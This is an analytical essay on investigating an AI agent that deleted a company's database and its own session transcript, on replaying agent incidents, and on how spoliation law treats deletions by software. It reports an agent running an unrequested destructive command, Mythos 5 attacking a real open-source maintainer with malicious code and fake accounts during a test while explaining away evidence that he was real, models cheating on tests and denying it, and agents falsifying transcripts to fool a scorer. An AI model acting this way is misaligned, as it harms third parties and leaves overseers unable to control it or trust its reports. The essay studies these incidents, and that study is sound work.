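The agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given" in the reply that Crane published as its confession, and Live Science took the title of its article from that line. The agent also said it had guessed instead of checking and had run a destructive command nobody had asked for.

The reply is probably weak evidence of why the agent acted. A person explaining an action can at least try to remember their reasons, but the model had no separate memory of its reasons to consult. It produced the reply from the text in its context window, which would normally include the project's safety rules, its own commands and a question from an angry customer. Another model given the same text could have compared the commands with the rules and written much the same confession without having deleted anything. Live Science also points out that agents can be sycophantic, and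 someone in Crane's position would expect an apology.

The confession, if taken at face value, also counts against deliberate wrongdoing, because it admits to carelessness. The agent wrote, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." If that is true, the agent didn't know it was about to destroy live data, so it can't have deleted the volume in order to destroy that data.

Other models err in the opposite direction, by not admitting misconduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An agent's account of itself can thus be too harsh or too kind, and it is hard to tell which from the account alone. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out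 of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because its reply may mention a file or a rule that someone can check. If Fernhill's agent had said that it deleted the disk after a storage warning, the infrastructure provider could look for the warning, which would be the evidence rather than the agent's reply.

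### Replaying the AISI incident

Investigators can test an explanation of the agent's actions by replaying the event. They restore the situation the agent was in, run the same model from that point many times, and count how often it does the same thing. They can also change one fact and see whether the count changes.

AISI carried out an unusually thorough replay after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created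 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

The same kind of uncertainty arose in a case where the agent was not destroying records. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to answer that in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

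The researchers took the transcript up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, condensed it into a summary, as a harness does in any long session, and let the model continue from there. An AI simulator with no internet access made up the result of each command based on the original transcripts, so nobody was at risk. The researchers also wrote 16 additions to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. In separate trials, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

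A mistake about the maintainer doesn't seem to explain Mythos 5's attack on its own, because better information didn't stop it. After the researchers had added about four pieces of information, the model usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

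This makes awareness an unreliable test. The model could state the facts when asked, but in the middle of the task it often wrote, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such bad arguments, and every one they saw the models use favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to analyse. If they are right, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer to finish its task, not to hurt anyone, and explained away the evidence that the maintainer was real.

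The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they had said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A lawyer trying to prove that a model "knew" could probably find a wording that supported the claim.

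### Why a replay shows only a tendency

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. Repeated replays therefore measure how often a model does something in a given situation. If it attacks in 25 of 25 trials, the true rate is very likely above 88%. If it attacks in 3 of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Neither result establishes what happened in a particular session. A model that deletes its log in one trial out of ten may or may not have deleted it in the real session.

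The restored situation also never exactly matches the original. The harness's summary had described real people in terms such as "persona" and "sim", and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in every trial. This made sense for what they wanted to learn, but it meant that no trial was an exact rerun.

Models may also detect that they are in a replay. In a broader AISI evaluation of 100 invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left that model out of their main analysis of the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs in the broader evaluation, against 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of their behaviour, and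 the researchers could not separate the two explanations. A developer that relies on a replay to clear a model faces the same problem.

Even so, a replay could provide useful evidence about Fernhill. Investigators could restore the moment before the agent deleted the disk and run it 100 times with the transcript on that disk, then 100 times with the transcript stored elsewhere and the agent told so. If the agent deleted the disk 80 times in both sets, the transcript was probably not the reason. If the number fell from 80 to 10, a better explanation would be that the agent meant to destroy the transcript. In a third set, investigators could tell the agent that nobody would ever read the transcript, to test whether it was trying to hide the contents.

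For this, someone must have saved:

- the exact version of the model, in a form that investigators can run
- everything in the model's context at that moment, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary of earlier work
- the settings, such as how much reasoning the model was allowed
- enough of the files and command results for a simulator to answer new commands believably

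Fernhill has none of this by the time Ruiz reaches the hotel. The developer had the context until 2 April. It may still have the model, but companies withdraw models, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents. Without the saved context, investigators could still test the model on invented situations like Fernhill's, as AISI did with its 100 scenarios. The results might help the developer decide whether to withdraw the model, but a court would learn little from them about what happened on 3 March.

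### Recovering authorship without a log

Some information can survive in the text an agent leaves behind. Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which uses a secret key to slightly shift the model's choice of words as it writes. The shifts form a statistical pattern that a reader would not notice, but an auditor with a register of the keys can later use it to work out which of several agents wrote which passage, even if the logs are missing.

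The tests used groups of four to six agents that produced a text together. The method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its score fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%, while the comparison methods scored at most 4.17%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is ordinary accuracy, it is barely better than chance. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the researchers may have used a stricter measure.

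The developer or tool maker must have turned on the marking before the agent wrote anything, so it can't be added after an incident. It also needs a fair amount of text, and a delete command is very short. If Fernhill had been running five marked agents, the method might have shown which one wrote a surviving note about the clean-up, but not why that agent deleted the disk. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery cannot check whether an agent followed the rules or repair a record that someone has altered.

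### What a missing log proves

If the log is gone and there is nothing to replay, the loss itself may be evidence. People often treat a missing record as suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when this suspicion is justified.

Let D mean that the agent deliberately concealed what it did, A that any loss was accidental, and L that the log is missing. Then:

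P(D given L) = P(L given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(L given D) × P(D) + P(L given A) × P(A)]

At Fernhill, the missing log gives the court almost no evidence about whether the agent was hiding something, because the log was on the disk that the agent deleted and would almost certainly be lost either way. As an illustrative example, suppose the chance of deliberate concealment is 5% before anyone looks for the log, and the chance of losing the log is 98% if the agent was hiding something and 95% if it wasn't. In 10,000 such incidents, 500 would involve concealment, and 490 of those would lose the log. Of the 9,500 accidents, 9,025 would lose it too. The chance that a missing log points to concealment is therefore 490 out of 9,515, or just over 5%.

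Now suppose the log was on a different machine, and deleting it took a separate act. An agent trying to hide its actions might delete the log 60% of the time, while an accident would delete it perhaps 1% of the time. Concealment now accounts for 300 missing logs and accidents for 95, so the chance that a missing log is due to concealment rises to 300 out of 395, or about 76%.

| Where the log was | Starting chance of concealment | Chance of loss if deliberate | Chance of loss if accidental | Chance of concealment once the log is missing |
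|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the deleted disk | 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Elsewhere, needing a separate act | 5% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 76% |
| Elsewhere, but concealment is rarer | 1% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 38% |
| Elsewhere, but accidents often reach it | 5% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 24% |

The strength of a lost log as evidence of deliberate action depends on the ratio between the chance of loss if the agent acted deliberately and the chance if it did not. On the shared disk, the ratio is close to 1, so the loss is barely evidence either way. With the separate log, it is 60. A log that expires on schedule also has a ratio close to 1, because it disappears whatever the agent did.

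The last two rows show that the 76% is fragile. If a faulty clean-up script loses one in ten of the separate logs, the figure drops to 24%, well short of what a civil court requires. Unlike Ruiz, Fernhill would know about such a script.

The calculation also leaves out the engineer, who could have deleted a separate log to protect his job. If that is a realistic possibility, the missing log may still show that somebody acted deliberately, but part of the 76% applies to him rather than the agent. The infrastructure provider's records might identify the account that deleted the log. If the agent was working under the engineer's own account, they would not show whether he or the agent deleted it.

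## What do courts do when a party destroys evidence?

The best-known case on missing evidence is *Armory v Delamirie*, which the English Court of King's Bench decided in 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused and asked for the jewel back, and the apprentice gave him the empty socket.

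The boy sued, but he could hardly prove the jewel's value when only the goldsmith could produce it. Several members of the trade told the court what a jewel of the best quality that fitted the socket would be worth. Chief Justice Pratt directed the jury to award that sum unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not so fine, and the jury did. Lawyers now call this an adverse inference, a conclusion that missing evidence would have harmed the party responsible for its absence.

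### Two reasons for an adverse inference

Stephen Breyer, then an American appeals court judge, explained why courts do this in *Nation-Wide Check Corporation v. Forest Hills Distributors* (1982). Forest Hills had sold money orders for Nation-Wide and then collapsed, owing it about $71,000. To be paid ahead of the other creditors, Nation-Wide had to trace its money through Forest Hills' bank accounts, which required the old cheques. Gordon, one of the people winding up the business, knew about the claim. Ten days after Nation-Wide sued, he asked a senior colleague whether to keep paying for storage, and he abandoned the cheques to the landlord on the advice he received.

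The trial judge did not think Gordon had acted in bad faith, but found that he had discarded the records "in knowing disregard" of the claim. The judge therefore inferred that the cheques would have let Nation-Wide trace the money, and Breyer's court upheld the inference.

Breyer's evidentiary reason for the adverse inference was that a party who knows a document matters to a lawsuit and destroys it is more likely to have had something to fear from it than a party who keeps it. The same comparison of probabilities makes Fernhill's missing transcript such weak evidence. His policy reason was that the inference discourages people from destroying evidence and puts the risk of a mistaken judgment on the party who wrongfully created it.

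Breyer pointed out that the evidentiary reason cannot explain *Armory*. The goldsmith's refusal to return the jewel suggested that it was worth something, but not that it was of the best quality. Pratt must also have wanted to punish him and deter others.

Both reasons support an inference when someone burns a document to keep it out of court. If they lose it through carelessness, the evidentiary reason mostly disappears, but the person who needed the document is just as badly off. American courts disagreed for years about how to handle careless losses.

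### The dispute over negligence

*Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp* (2002), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, is the strongest statement in favour of a careless party's opponent. Residential Funding had promised to retrieve emails from its backup tapes, but produced none from the last three months of 1998, the period that mattered most. It handed over the tapes only days before the trial. DeGeorge's technicians found 950,000 emails on them within four days but could print only about 4,000 during the trial, and Residential Funding won $96.4 million.

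The trial judge had refused an adverse inference because she found neither bad faith nor gross negligence. The Second Circuit held that ordinary negligence could be enough, since "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence", and sent the case back. The emails were handed over late, not destroyed, but the court applied the same reasoning to destroyed evidence. The court still required some evidence that the missing material would have helped the party asking for the inference.

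Other federal appeals courts disagreed. *Dealing with Prejudice* (Allman, 2020) cites the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Aramburu v. Boeing* (1997), which held that negligence alone does not suggest a party knew its case was weak. A company operating nationwide could therefore face a severe penalty in New York for a mistake that would have been forgivable in Denver. Allman, a former corporate general counsel, argues that this led careful companies to keep far too much information. In 2006 the federal rule-makers tried to protect parties whose computer systems had deleted information during routine, good-faith operation. That protection achieved little because judges could still impose sanctions under their general power to control litigation.

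### Rule 37(e), step by step

The current Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect in December 2015. It covers only electronic information, and EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces it with the drafters' official note. Before a court can order anything under it, the court must find that:

1. a party should have kept the information, because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable
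2. the information is gone because that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it
3. nobody can restore it or replace it through further discovery

Fernhill's agent deleted the transcript within minutes of deleting the database. If Fernhill had no reason to expect a lawsuit by then, the rule does not apply to that loss.

"Reasonable steps" do not have to be perfect, and courts consider a party's resources and litigation experience. The drafters' note lists events that can destroy information despite a party's reasonable efforts, such as a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malware attack. But a judge may consider how much the party knew about such risks and what it did to guard against them.

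The third step spares courts many arguments. If PocketOS had faced a lawsuit over its deleted database, Railway's recovery of the data would have ruled out sanctions for losing it.

If all three conditions hold and the judge finds prejudice, meaning that the loss has harmed the other side's case, subdivision (e)(1) allows measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge can let the parties tell the jury about the loss, or exclude specific evidence that the missing information might have contradicted. The rule leaves open who has to prove prejudice, because it may be unfair to make someone prove the importance of a file they never saw.

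Subdivision (e)(2) allows much harsher sanctions. The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment. The judge may impose these sanctions only after finding an "intent to deprive", meaning that the party acted to stop the other side from using the information in the lawsuit. The judge does not have to find prejudice separately, because the intent suggests that the information would have helped the other side. Even after finding intent, the judge can choose a milder measure.

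The drafters rejected *Residential Funding* by name. They reasoned that carelessness, even when it is gross, gives no logical ground for concluding that the missing material would have hurt the party that lost it. The material may have favoured either side, so an adverse inference could change the outcome of a trial in a way that the information itself never would have.

This answers one part of *Residential Funding*, where the Second Circuit said that gross negligence could itself support a finding that the missing evidence was harmful to the party who lost it. But the court gave a different reason for allowing an inference after ordinary negligence, which was that the party who lost the evidence, rather than the innocent party, should bear the risk that it was important. Under Rule 37(e), the innocent party bears whatever part of that risk the (e)(1) measures don't remove.

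### A careless deletion in court

In *Steinarsdottir v. Tripscout* (2025), the federal trial court in Washington, DC, applied both subdivisions to careless losses. Asa Steinarsdottir sued Tripscout for reposting her social media content without permission. Each side accused the other of destroying evidence, and Judge Christopher Cooper sanctioned both.

In March 2021 Steinarsdottir emailed Tripscout to complain of copyright infringement. She offered to settle and mentioned that her law firm was documenting the infringements. Tripscout said it immediately removed the posts. Cooper held that the email had given Tripscout reasonable notice of a lawsuit, so it should have kept the posts and the data about them. Tripscout argued that it had only done what she asked. But it could have archived the posts, which would have taken them down and kept the data, and it did archive some of them. Cooper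 found that deleting the rest was negligent.

Cooper then considered whether the lost evidence could be replaced. Steinarsdottir had screenshots of the posts, but she could not replace the figures for views, likes and shares, which might have helped her show how much Tripscout had earned from her work. He found that this was enough for prejudice under (e)(1) and ruled that if the case went to trial, she could present evidence about the loss and the jury could weigh it with everything else.

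He refused to go further. Tripscout seemed to have deleted the posts in a rush to satisfy her. It had archived some and deleted others, which suggested a lack of coordination rather than a plan.

Steinarsdottir had lost all her iPhone and iMessage data from before 2 June 2023, three days after she sued. Her messages might have shown when she first learned of the reposts, which mattered because copyright claims expire after three years. Tripscout could not know what was in the messages, so Cooper required only a plausible account of what they might have contained. Steinarsdottir never explained the loss. Cooper agreed that the timing was suspicious but did not think it proved intent. He allowed Tripscout to tell the jury about the missing messages and ordered Steinarsdottir to hand over the original screenshots, which could help show when she found the reposts.

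If Ruiz got past the first step of the rule, she could probably expect something similar. Her lawyer could tell the jury that Fernhill had kept its only transcript where the agent could delete it. But without proof of intent, the judge could not tell the jurors to presume the transcript would have shown a careless instruction.

### Inferring intent

People who destroy evidence rarely admit why they did it, so judges infer intent from the circumstances. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) lists the timing of the deletion, the method, the reason some evidence survived and the organisation's policies on keeping records. The lack of a believable explanation can also count heavily. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, the judge seems to have found intent without much difficulty. An executive had deleted emails and urged others to do the same, and the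 company would not pay an expert a nominal fee to assess the full damage.

Judges sometimes infer intent from extreme neglect. In *Skanska v. Bagelheads* (2023), an appeals court upheld sanctions against a company that had made no effort to save mobile phone data until at least seven months after its litigation hold, the instruction to stop deleting relevant material. The court saw "no cogent explanation, apart from bad faith". Another judge concluded from the "stunningly derelict" failures of several employees at the railway company CSX that the company had intended to deprive the other side of evidence. These decisions are hard to reconcile with *Steinarsdottir*, where a party lost her messages around the time she sued and offered no explanation, yet the court did not find intent.

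A party can also delete something on purpose without the intent the rule requires. In *Ayers v. Heritage-Crystal Clean* (2022), the judge believed that Ayers had deliberately deleted the information, but not to keep it from the other side.

A company that must keep logs for some other reason does not automatically have a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit. But Joseph notes in *Rule 37(e)* that if a party knew about such a separate record-keeping duty, usually complied with it and then ignored it, a court may infer that the loss was intentional.

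The rule does not set a standard of proof for intent. Some judges require clear and convincing evidence, while others apply the lower, ordinary civil standard. In *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion* (2023), the judge thought it "just as likely" that someone had approved a deletion through inattention, so the claim of intent failed under either standard. The choice of standard matters most when a court thinks concealment is probable but far from certain. In the earlier Bayes example, the case with a separate log had a 76% chance of concealment, which would meet the ordinary standard but might well fail the higher one.

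Most judges decide themselves whether the party intended to deprive its opponent of the lost information. Others leave that question to the jury and instruct jurors that they may presume the information was unfavourable to the party only if they first find that intent.

### Has the federal rule worked?

Critics worry that parties now have too little reason to preserve evidence. Logikcull, which sells software for handling electronic evidence, asked whether the rule meant "the end of sanctions" and reported that litigants were over a third less likely to face sanctions for spoliation than in 2014. The law professor Charles Yablon predicted in 2017 that people would preserve somewhat less. The rule does limit what judges can do in some bad cases. In a 2023 decision summarised in Sidley's *Convergent Distributors of Texas LLC v. Alexander Capital LP*, Judge Jed Rakoff found that a bankruptcy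 trustee had been "clearly negligent and arguably grossly negligent", but concluded that he had no power to give an adverse inference.

Allman answers that there is no evidence of parties preserving less, and that the rule was meant to reduce harsh sanctions. He sat on the panel that called in 2010 for a new rule, so he is hardly neutral. Such evidence would also be hard to find, because nobody counts the records that parties should have saved but didn't. The evidence that the rule would save companies money was weak too. Large companies gave equivocal testimony about the savings, and the drafters decided they were too uncertain to justify seriously limiting judges' discretion.

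Allman argues more persuasively that (e)(1) gives judges an option between imposing a severe sanction and doing nothing. Once the jury hears about the loss, lawyers can usually argue for whatever inference they like. In *EPAC Technologies v. HarperCollins* (2020), the Sixth Circuit approved an instruction telling jurors that a party had negligently failed to keep data that "may have shown" certain facts, and that they could give this whatever weight they thought right. A jury that dislikes careless companies could reach the same result as it would under *Residential Funding*. However, some judges tell jurors not to speculate about what the lost information contained, which removes much of the benefit. A customer such as Ruiz could not be sure beforehand which instruction she would get.

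### State courts

Ruiz's case would probably not reach a federal court. Federal courts generally hear ordinary contract and negligence disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and she has lost $9,000. State courts have their own rules on spoliation, which MWL's *Spoliation of Evidence Chart* (2018) sets out state by state.

New York has kept much of the approach that the federal drafters rejected. Chao writes in *From Ether to Evidence* that negligence can still justify sanctions there, including an adverse inference. In *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015), New York's highest court found that the defendants had been negligent, but not grossly negligent, in failing to preserve electronic records. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the lost records were relevant and, if so, whether to impose sanctions.

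When a party loses evidence through gross negligence, the innocent party may not have to prove that the evidence mattered. Goldberg Segalla's *NYCAL Court Grants Spoliation Motion Against Pipe Manufacturer* describes a case where an employee of the manufacturer J-M had destroyed documents and others were lost in an office move. The judge called the loss in the move "gross negligence at a minimum", presumed that all the missing documents were relevant, and found the plaintiff entitled to "the strongest adverse inference". If Fernhill had been grossly negligent in looking after its transcript, a court taking that approach might presume that the transcript would have helped Ruiz show that Fernhill was also grossly negligent in using the agent.

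Chao thinks New York gives its judges too much discretion, and would like the state to adopt something close to Rule 37(e) for electronic evidence. He also proposes letting courts make third parties outside the lawsuit pay costs if they fail to preserve evidence after receiving formal notice. New York's highest court refused in *Ortega v. City of New York* (2007) to let a litigant sue a third party for negligently destroying evidence, although at least eight states recognise a separate claim for intentional spoliation. If Ruiz sued only Fernhill in New York, she would have little recourse against a developer that carelessly deleted its own copy of the session.

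### England

*Armory* is still good law in England. The New Law Journal reports that its principle on missing evidence has featured in several significant recent decisions and is relevant to phone hacking, professional negligence and personal injury claims. Legal Action Group's *Desert Island Judgments* attributes the case's lasting importance to its other ruling, that someone who finds an object can keep it against everyone except the rightful owner.

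English judges usually try civil cases without a jury, so they weigh the loss of evidence themselves instead of deciding what to tell jurors about it. In *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a judge who has difficulty choosing between the two sides' evidence may resolve the doubt against the party that destroyed the records. The judge does not have to reject testimony that seems truthful. This could help Ruiz if the evidence about the engineer's instruction were evenly balanced. But if the judge believed the engineer's testimony that he wrote "test system only", the missing transcript would not change that.

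## Does the law on destroyed evidence reach a deletion made by software?

In most spoliation cases, a person deleted the evidence or neglected to save it. Fernhill's engineer only told an agent to tidy the test system, and the agent deleted the disk with the transcript on it. To hold the loss against Fernhill, Ruiz would have to show that Fernhill already had a duty to keep the transcript. In a federal court, severe sanctions would also require proof that Fernhill intended to deprive her of it. If another company held the last copy, Fernhill would argue that it had not lost any evidence itself.

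### Minutes between the harm and the loss

When the agent started work on 3 March, Fernhill's customers had no cause for complaint, so Fernhill had no reason to expect a lawsuit and no duty yet to preserve evidence. A few minutes later, the database and the transcript were both gone, before anyone at Fernhill knew of a reason to order a litigation hold or had time to do so.

Ruiz's lawyer could argue that deleting the database made a lawsuit foreseeable, since a company that destroys its customers' bookings should expect some customers to sue. But only the agent had information about the deletion at that point, and no person at Fernhill knew. Agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a court applied that principle to software, Fernhill would have "known" about the deletion at once and, minutes later, breached its duty to preserve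 evidence. This seems a strained result, because the duty exists to make companies stop deleting evidence and Fernhill had no chance to stop. The argument would also fail if the agent had deleted the disk first.

Courts sometimes sanction a party for data lost before its litigation hold reached the right people. Sidley (2024) summarises a federal decision from New York in which a defendant added some employees to its hold three days after their data was gone. The judge granted sanctions but did not find an intent to deprive, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay. The duty to preserve data can therefore begin before anyone issues a hold, but for a court to impose sanctions, it must begin before the loss.

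Suing in a state court would not solve this problem. Even New York's courts, which can sanction a party for negligently destroying evidence, require that the party had a duty to preserve it at the time. Only a duty to keep records before any dispute exists would cover the few minutes that matter at Fernhill.

Once Fernhill restores the backup, it knows that it has lost every booking made after that backup was taken, and that some of those customers will soon arrive at hotels. From then on it should keep whatever evidence remains. It can't name Ruiz, but the duty doesn't depend on knowing who will sue. The most valuable evidence is the developer's copy of the session, which exists until 2 April. Ruiz may have a better argument about Fernhill's inaction during that month than about the deletion itself.

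### Automatic deletion at Google

Three federal judges have considered the automatic deletion of evidence by software, all in antitrust cases against Google. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees had turned on a "history" setting.

Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over its control of app distribution on Android phones. Google told the employees concerned to turn chat history on when they discussed the case, but left the decision to them and never checked. In *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Edelman quotes many employees who asked colleagues to turn history off. One wrote that "history is a liability". Another mentioned being on a legal hold but still preferred to keep history off.

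In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve its employees' chats and had intended to deprive its opponents of them. The chats were deleted automatically, but he based his findings on what people at Google had done. Google could have turned chat history on for everyone under a litigation hold and chose not to. It had also assured him in October 2020 that it was preserving the evidence, without mentioning that chats were still being deleted every day.

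Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' costs of raising the issue, and waited to see the other evidence before choosing a further sanction. As Allman notes, he refused to let the lost chats decide the whole antitrust case. He eventually told the jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the chats would have hurt Google. After hearing what he called "evasive" testimony from Google's chief legal officer, he said a mandatory inference would be justified, but kept the milder instruction. The jury found for Epic. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google* (2025) reports that the appeals court upheld the verdict.

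The American government complained about the same practice in its own lawsuit over Google's search business. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* quotes Judge Amit Mehta's first order, in which he said he could not yet find an intent to deprive or decide whether Google's precautions had been reasonable. He asked for Google's hold notices and for statements from 20 employees about how they used chat. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had broken antitrust law, but he declined to impose sanctions because they would not "move the needle" on its liability. He warned that a company that leaves its employees to identify and save evidence "does so at its own peril", but he never decided why Google had let the chats disappear.

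Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in a third case, over online advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes her view that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable". She had already found enough evidence to rule against Google, so she saw no need for sanctions.

The outcomes probably differed more because of who decided the facts than because of any disagreement about the law. Donato had to instruct a jury about the missing chats, while Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and did not need the chats to find Google liable. This is not very encouraging for Ruiz, because all three judges had plenty of other evidence about what Google had done, and she has almost none about what the engineer told the agent. She would have to rely mostly on an adverse inference, and Donato was unwilling to give missing evidence that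 much weight.

Under the Play Store ruling, the federal rule can apply to a company even when software did the deleting. Donato looked for intent in the people who left Google's chat system running during a lawsuit, because the system had no purpose of its own. Nobody at Fernhill made a comparable choice on 3 March. But suppose Ruiz sues in May, and Fernhill still lets the same agent work, with the same access, on a machine that holds other relevant transcripts. If the agent deletes those too, Fernhill will have known about the lawsuit, the danger and an easy way to prevent the deletion.

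Even then, the comparison with Google isn't exact, because Google knew that its system would delete the messages within a day, while Fernhill would know only that its agent might delete the transcripts. Leaving the agent running would look more like recklessness than an intent to destroy evidence, unless someone at Fernhill had written something like "history is a liability".

### Can a company inherit its agent's purpose?

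A company can form intentions only through people, so courts already attribute employees' intentions to their employers. Allman describes the method as a "nuanced version" of *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. In *Decker v. Target* (2018), Target had not properly instructed the employees who failed to keep records, and a federal court in Utah concluded from this that the company had intended to deprive its opponent of them. The court did not require proof that any employee had set out to hide something.

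Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it through the same doctrines. They propose that courts consider, among other things, how much initiative the system showed and whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles. In one experiment, they put agents through a series of failures, and no agent drifted from its goal in fifty trials. They stress that attributing conduct for one legal purpose does not settle whether to attribute it for another. A court could therefore treat the deletion of the database as Fernhill's own act in a negligence claim without finding that Fernhill intended to destroy evidence.

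The simplest case is a manager telling an agent to delete incriminating messages, because the intent is the manager's. At Fernhill, the agent would have had to form the intent itself. Even if a replay strongly suggested that it deleted the transcript to hide what it had done to the database, Ruiz would still have to show whom it was hiding this from. During the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. Fernhill's agent might similarly have wanted to hide its mistake from the engineer. That would not be enough under the federal rule, because the agent had no lawsuit in mind.

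In *Manning v. Safelite* (2021), a man suing for employment discrimination deleted Facebook messages after he filed his case. He said he needed to free up memory on his phone. The court accepted that the loss had harmed the defendants but did not conclude that he had meant to deprive them of the messages. If the agent deleted the disk because it was full, Fernhill would have much the same explanation and, unlike his, its deletion would have happened before the lawsuit.

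An agent that hides its mistakes from the engineer is also deceiving Fernhill. Under an exception in agency law, an employer generally isn't treated as knowing what an employee knew if the employee was working against the employer for purely personal ends. It isn't obvious how this exception applies to software, because an agent that conceals an error to finish its task is in one sense still doing Fernhill's work.

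Attributing a deletion also requires a person or company to attribute it to. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders who can be found and questioned. An AI agent sometimes acts without an identifiable human in that role. Ruiz does not have this problem, because Fernhill deployed the agent and Fernhill's engineer gave the instruction.

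### Judging software by objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) offers a way to avoid asking what an agent intended. It starts from the premise that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. A company could therefore escape liability that depends on intention by using a program instead of a person.

One proposed remedy is for courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another is to set intention aside and judge whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care, even where the law would require proof of purpose or recklessness if a human had acted. Both remedies hold people and companies responsible rather than the program.

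Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers people's intentions. They think the best reason is to protect human liberty, since people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may hold back from saying or doing valuable things. An American public figure who sues for defamation must therefore show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A program has no liberty to protect, and the fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. If a chatbot invents a crime and accuses someone of it, Ayres and Balkin would have the court ask whether the designers took reasonable precautions.

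Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation and copyright, but not to lost evidence, where it works less well. The loss of the transcript was a foreseeable consequence of deleting the disk that held it. If a court presumed that the agent intended this loss and attributed the intention to Fernhill, it could treat almost any careless deletion by an agent as deliberate. The other remedy would allow an adverse inference whenever a company had been careless about where it stored its agents' transcripts. That would revive, for AI alone, the negligence standard from *Residential Funding*, which the federal drafters rejected. Fernhill would be worse off than if the engineer had carelessly wiped the disk himself. They say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program, but that principle doesn't require a higher one.

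The liberty argument also doesn't address the drafters' main reason for requiring intent in Rule 37(e), which is that carelessly lost evidence may have favoured either side. That reason applies whether a person or an agent deleted the evidence. The argument about risk in *Residential Funding* supports an objective standard better than the liberty argument does, because Fernhill, not Ruiz, chose where to keep the transcript.

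Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack mental states, so responsibility must always lead back to a human. They think people who hold this view underestimate how often the law already constructs intent from outward behaviour, as it does when it convicts a corporation. The criticism is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to programs, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge in a footnote.

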